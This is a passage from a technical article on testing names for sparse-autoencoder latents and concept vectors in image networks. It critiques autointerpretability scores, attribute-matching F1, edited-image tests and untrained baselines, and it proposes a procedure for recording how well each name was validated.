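One explanation described green vegetation, especially the texture and veins of leaves, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real scores. The predictions for the first five squares were 9, 8, 4, 9 and 9, but the real scores were 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5. A correlation is not lowered by this kind of exaggeration, as long as the predictions rise and fall with the real scores.

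As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the squares. The average correlation for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on the content of the captions. Swapping the explanations between latents while keeping the captions in place would have shown more directly how much the score depends on the explanation.

This is another balanced test, with half of the images drawn from the latent's top ten and the other half chosen at random. It has few images from the middle of the range and no deliberately chosen hard negatives, so a name that is too narrow or slightly wrong could still do well. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the latent may be hard to describe, the captions may lack the relevant detail, or the language model may have predicted badly. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors can build up from one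 step to the next.

### The survey behind the score

Chiaburu and colleagues ran a survey to find out whether the score agrees with human judgement. They kept 16 of the 21 participants, excluding those who gave no explanation or a very vague one. Each person studied five images for each of two latents, one for branches and one for water, and wrote down what the latent responded to. They then predicted the scores for the squares of ten more images per latent as low, medium or high. This took 25 minutes on average.

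The latent scored zero everywhere on six of the 20 test images, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation for those. For each of the other 14, they calculated how well the language model's predictions matched the real scores, and how well people's predictions did. Across the 14 images, these two measures had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

The interval includes both very weak and very strong relationships. It may also be too narrow, because it treats the 14 images as independent when they come from only two latents. The water latent was easier than the branches latent for both the language model (0.88 against 0.66) and people (0.63 against 0.51). That difference alone would create some correlation between the model's results and people's, even if their results were unrelated within each latent.

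In the survey, people tended to predict well on the same images as the language model. But an analyst who sorts thousands of latents by this score assumes that the *latents* with high scores are the ones people can understand. The survey can't test that assumption because it covered only two latents, both with clear meanings. A more useful survey would cover perhaps 50 latents with high, middling and low scores, even if each person saw only a few of them.

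### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the autointerpretability score with established measures of sparse autoencoders. They trained three autoencoder designs on three networks and three datasets, giving 27 combinations. All 27 reproduced the activations well, with an explained variance of at least 0.89, but their average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

The autointerpretability score didn't correlate strongly with any other measure. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below -0.6, and all three involved the share of latents in use, the similarity between concept vectors, or the distance of the concept vectors from real activations. Two of the three correlations had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected.

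The choice of score can change the answer to a basic question, such as whether an autoencoder is easier to interpret than the network's own units. For the final layer of one network, the autoencoder scored higher than the original units on autointerpretability (0.35 against 0.28) but slightly lower on monosemanticity (0.050 against 0.060).

Disagreement between the measures doesn't show which one is wrong, and they may measure different things. But an analyst can't choose one for convenience and assume the others would have given the same result, and none of them replaces a test of the individual name.

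### Matching latents to annotated attributes

Klotz and colleagues start from the annotated attributes of their bird photographs, so they do not have to judge names written by people or models. To measure how well a latent matches an attribute, they calculate the F1 score between the images that have the attribute and those on which the latent is active.

To build a group of latents for one attribute, the method first picks the latent that matches the attribute best. It then sets aside the images that this latent covers and adds the latent that best matches the rest. The group counts as active on an image if at least one of its latents is active. The search stops when another latent wouldn't improve F1, or when the group reaches a fixed limit, usually three.

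In an invented example, 100 images show a striped belly. The first latent is active on 60 images, 50 of which have the attribute, so its F1 is 2 × 50 / (100 + 60) = 0.63. The second is active on 40 different images, 35 of which have the attribute. Together they are active on 100 images, 85 of which have the attribute, and F1 rises to 0.85. The name "striped belly" is therefore only partly right for either latent alone, but it fits the pair quite well.

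A large autoencoder will contain some good matches by luck. Suppose an attribute appears in 10 of 1,000 images and every latent is active on 10 images chosen at random. With 128 latents, there is a 39% chance that at least one shares two or more images with the attribute, which gives an F1 of at least 0.2. With 4,096 latents, this is practically certain. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder.

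The same caution applies to a program that picks the best of 20,000 words for a vector. Some word will fit the images well by chance, so the analyst should choose the name using one set of images and test it on another.

This method can only match latents to attributes that someone has annotated. One group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" also responded strongly to birds with orange underparts. Those birds count as errors under the annotations, but "orange plumage" seems a better name for the group. All the autoencoders did much worse than simple classifiers trained to recognise each attribute from the network's activations, so the activations contain information about these attributes that the individual latents don't capture.

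### Changing one attribute at a time

A good match can still come from something that usually accompanies the attribute. For example, the four top images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball, so the name "tennis" fits at least as well.

Klotz and colleagues therefore also test the matched latents on their edited photographs, each of which should differ from its original in only one attribute. Let z be 1 if a latent is active on the original image and 0 if it isn't, and let ẑ be the same for the edited image. For the group of latents matched to the added attribute, the response is

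δ_add = max ẑ − max z,

where each maximum is over the latents in the group. It is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. δ_rem is the same calculation for the group matched to the removed attribute. The final score takes the average of each over all pairs and subtracts:

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose 100 edits change a plain belly to a striped one. The "striped belly" group switches on 40 times and off 5 times, so Δ_add is 0.35. The "plain belly" group switches off 30 times and on 5 times, so Δ_rem is −0.25. The score is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The highest possible score is 2, or 1 for the everyday scenes, where the researchers only removed objects.

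This test catches a mistake that F1 can miss. If 80% of the birds have some attribute, a latent that is active on every image has an F1 of 0.89 for that attribute. That latent never changes between the two images of an edited pair, so its response is zero.

The edits aren't perfect. The researchers kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They checked every pair of scenes by eye, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. When they later inspected a sample of unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7% of them.

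Klotz and colleagues also measured how often an edit switched on or off the groups for attributes that it should not have changed. This happened in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. They consider this low, but it means a single edited image is weak evidence for a name. A latent might switch on even if the edit didn't target its concept, so an analyst should use many pairs and compare the result with the rate for unrelated latents.

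### Comparing with an untrained autoencoder

If a measure gives similar results for a trained autoencoder and one with random weights, a high value can't be evidence that the latents mean anything. Klotz and colleagues tested their own measures and three existing ones this way, comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations.

| Measure | What it looks at | Result without training |
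|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Agreement between latents and annotated attributes | Clearly lower |
| Paired-image score | Response when one attribute changes | Close to zero |
| Monosemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little change |
| FMS | How well latents predict attributes | Little change for birds, lower for scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together | Lower for random activations, higher for the untrained autoencoder |

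Only the matching and paired-image scores reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from the other two. CKNNA's failure to do so is understandable, since random weights can keep similar images close together without producing any latent that a person could name.

The researchers chose the check themselves, so it is hardly surprising that their own measures passed, and a different check might favour other measures. Passing is also only a minimum requirement. The "sports ball" latent came from a trained autoencoder and matched the attribute better than any other latent did, but the name was still doubtful.

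An analyst can run a similar check on names by taking the names of 20 other vectors from the same layer and testing each on the vector in question. If the proposed name doesn't score clearly higher than these other names, its score reflects something general about the layer or the test images. CoSy makes the same kind of comparison with random class names, and this takes little extra work once the test images exist.

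### What to record with each name

Without test results, readers can't tell whether a name is right 95% or 11% of the time. The following procedure produces a short record of those results that can stay next to the name.

1. Note which vector the name belongs to: the network, the layer, the discovery method and the particular run. Keep the top images, the probe dataset and the formula for the concept score.
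2. Write down the name, who or what proposed it, and which images they saw. List at least two rival names that fit the same images.
3. Set aside images that nobody used to choose the name. Check a random 100 active ones and record the share that fit the name, which is the recall.
4. Collect 100 images that fit the name, without looking at their scores, and record the share that are active, which is the precision. Include some that don't fit the rival names.
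5. Repeat the test with names borrowed from other vectors, and record their results too.
6. If the name will support a claim about the classifier, change the property in the image and the vector's score inside the network, and record what each does to the prediction.

The 200 images in steps 3 and 4 take about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. That is too long to spend on each of thousands of vectors, but reasonable for the few that an explanation depends on. For the rest, a machine-written name can help with searching, as long as the record marks it as untested.

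A vector should stay unnamed if no candidate clearly beats the borrowed names, because a label would hide the fact that nobody knows what the vector responds to. If the active images fall into unrelated groups, a list of the groups is more accurate than a single word. If two names fit and no available image or edit can separate them, the record should give both. An unnamed vector still has top images and an importance score, and it should be included in any explanation of a prediction that it affects.

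The stripes vector should stay unnamed for now, with a note that 60% of its active images show stripes but only 11% of striped images activate it. The next step is to compare the 1,200 striped images that activate it with the 9,600 that don't. The next name to test is whatever distinguishes the two sets, perhaps the width of the stripes or the kind of surface they are on.
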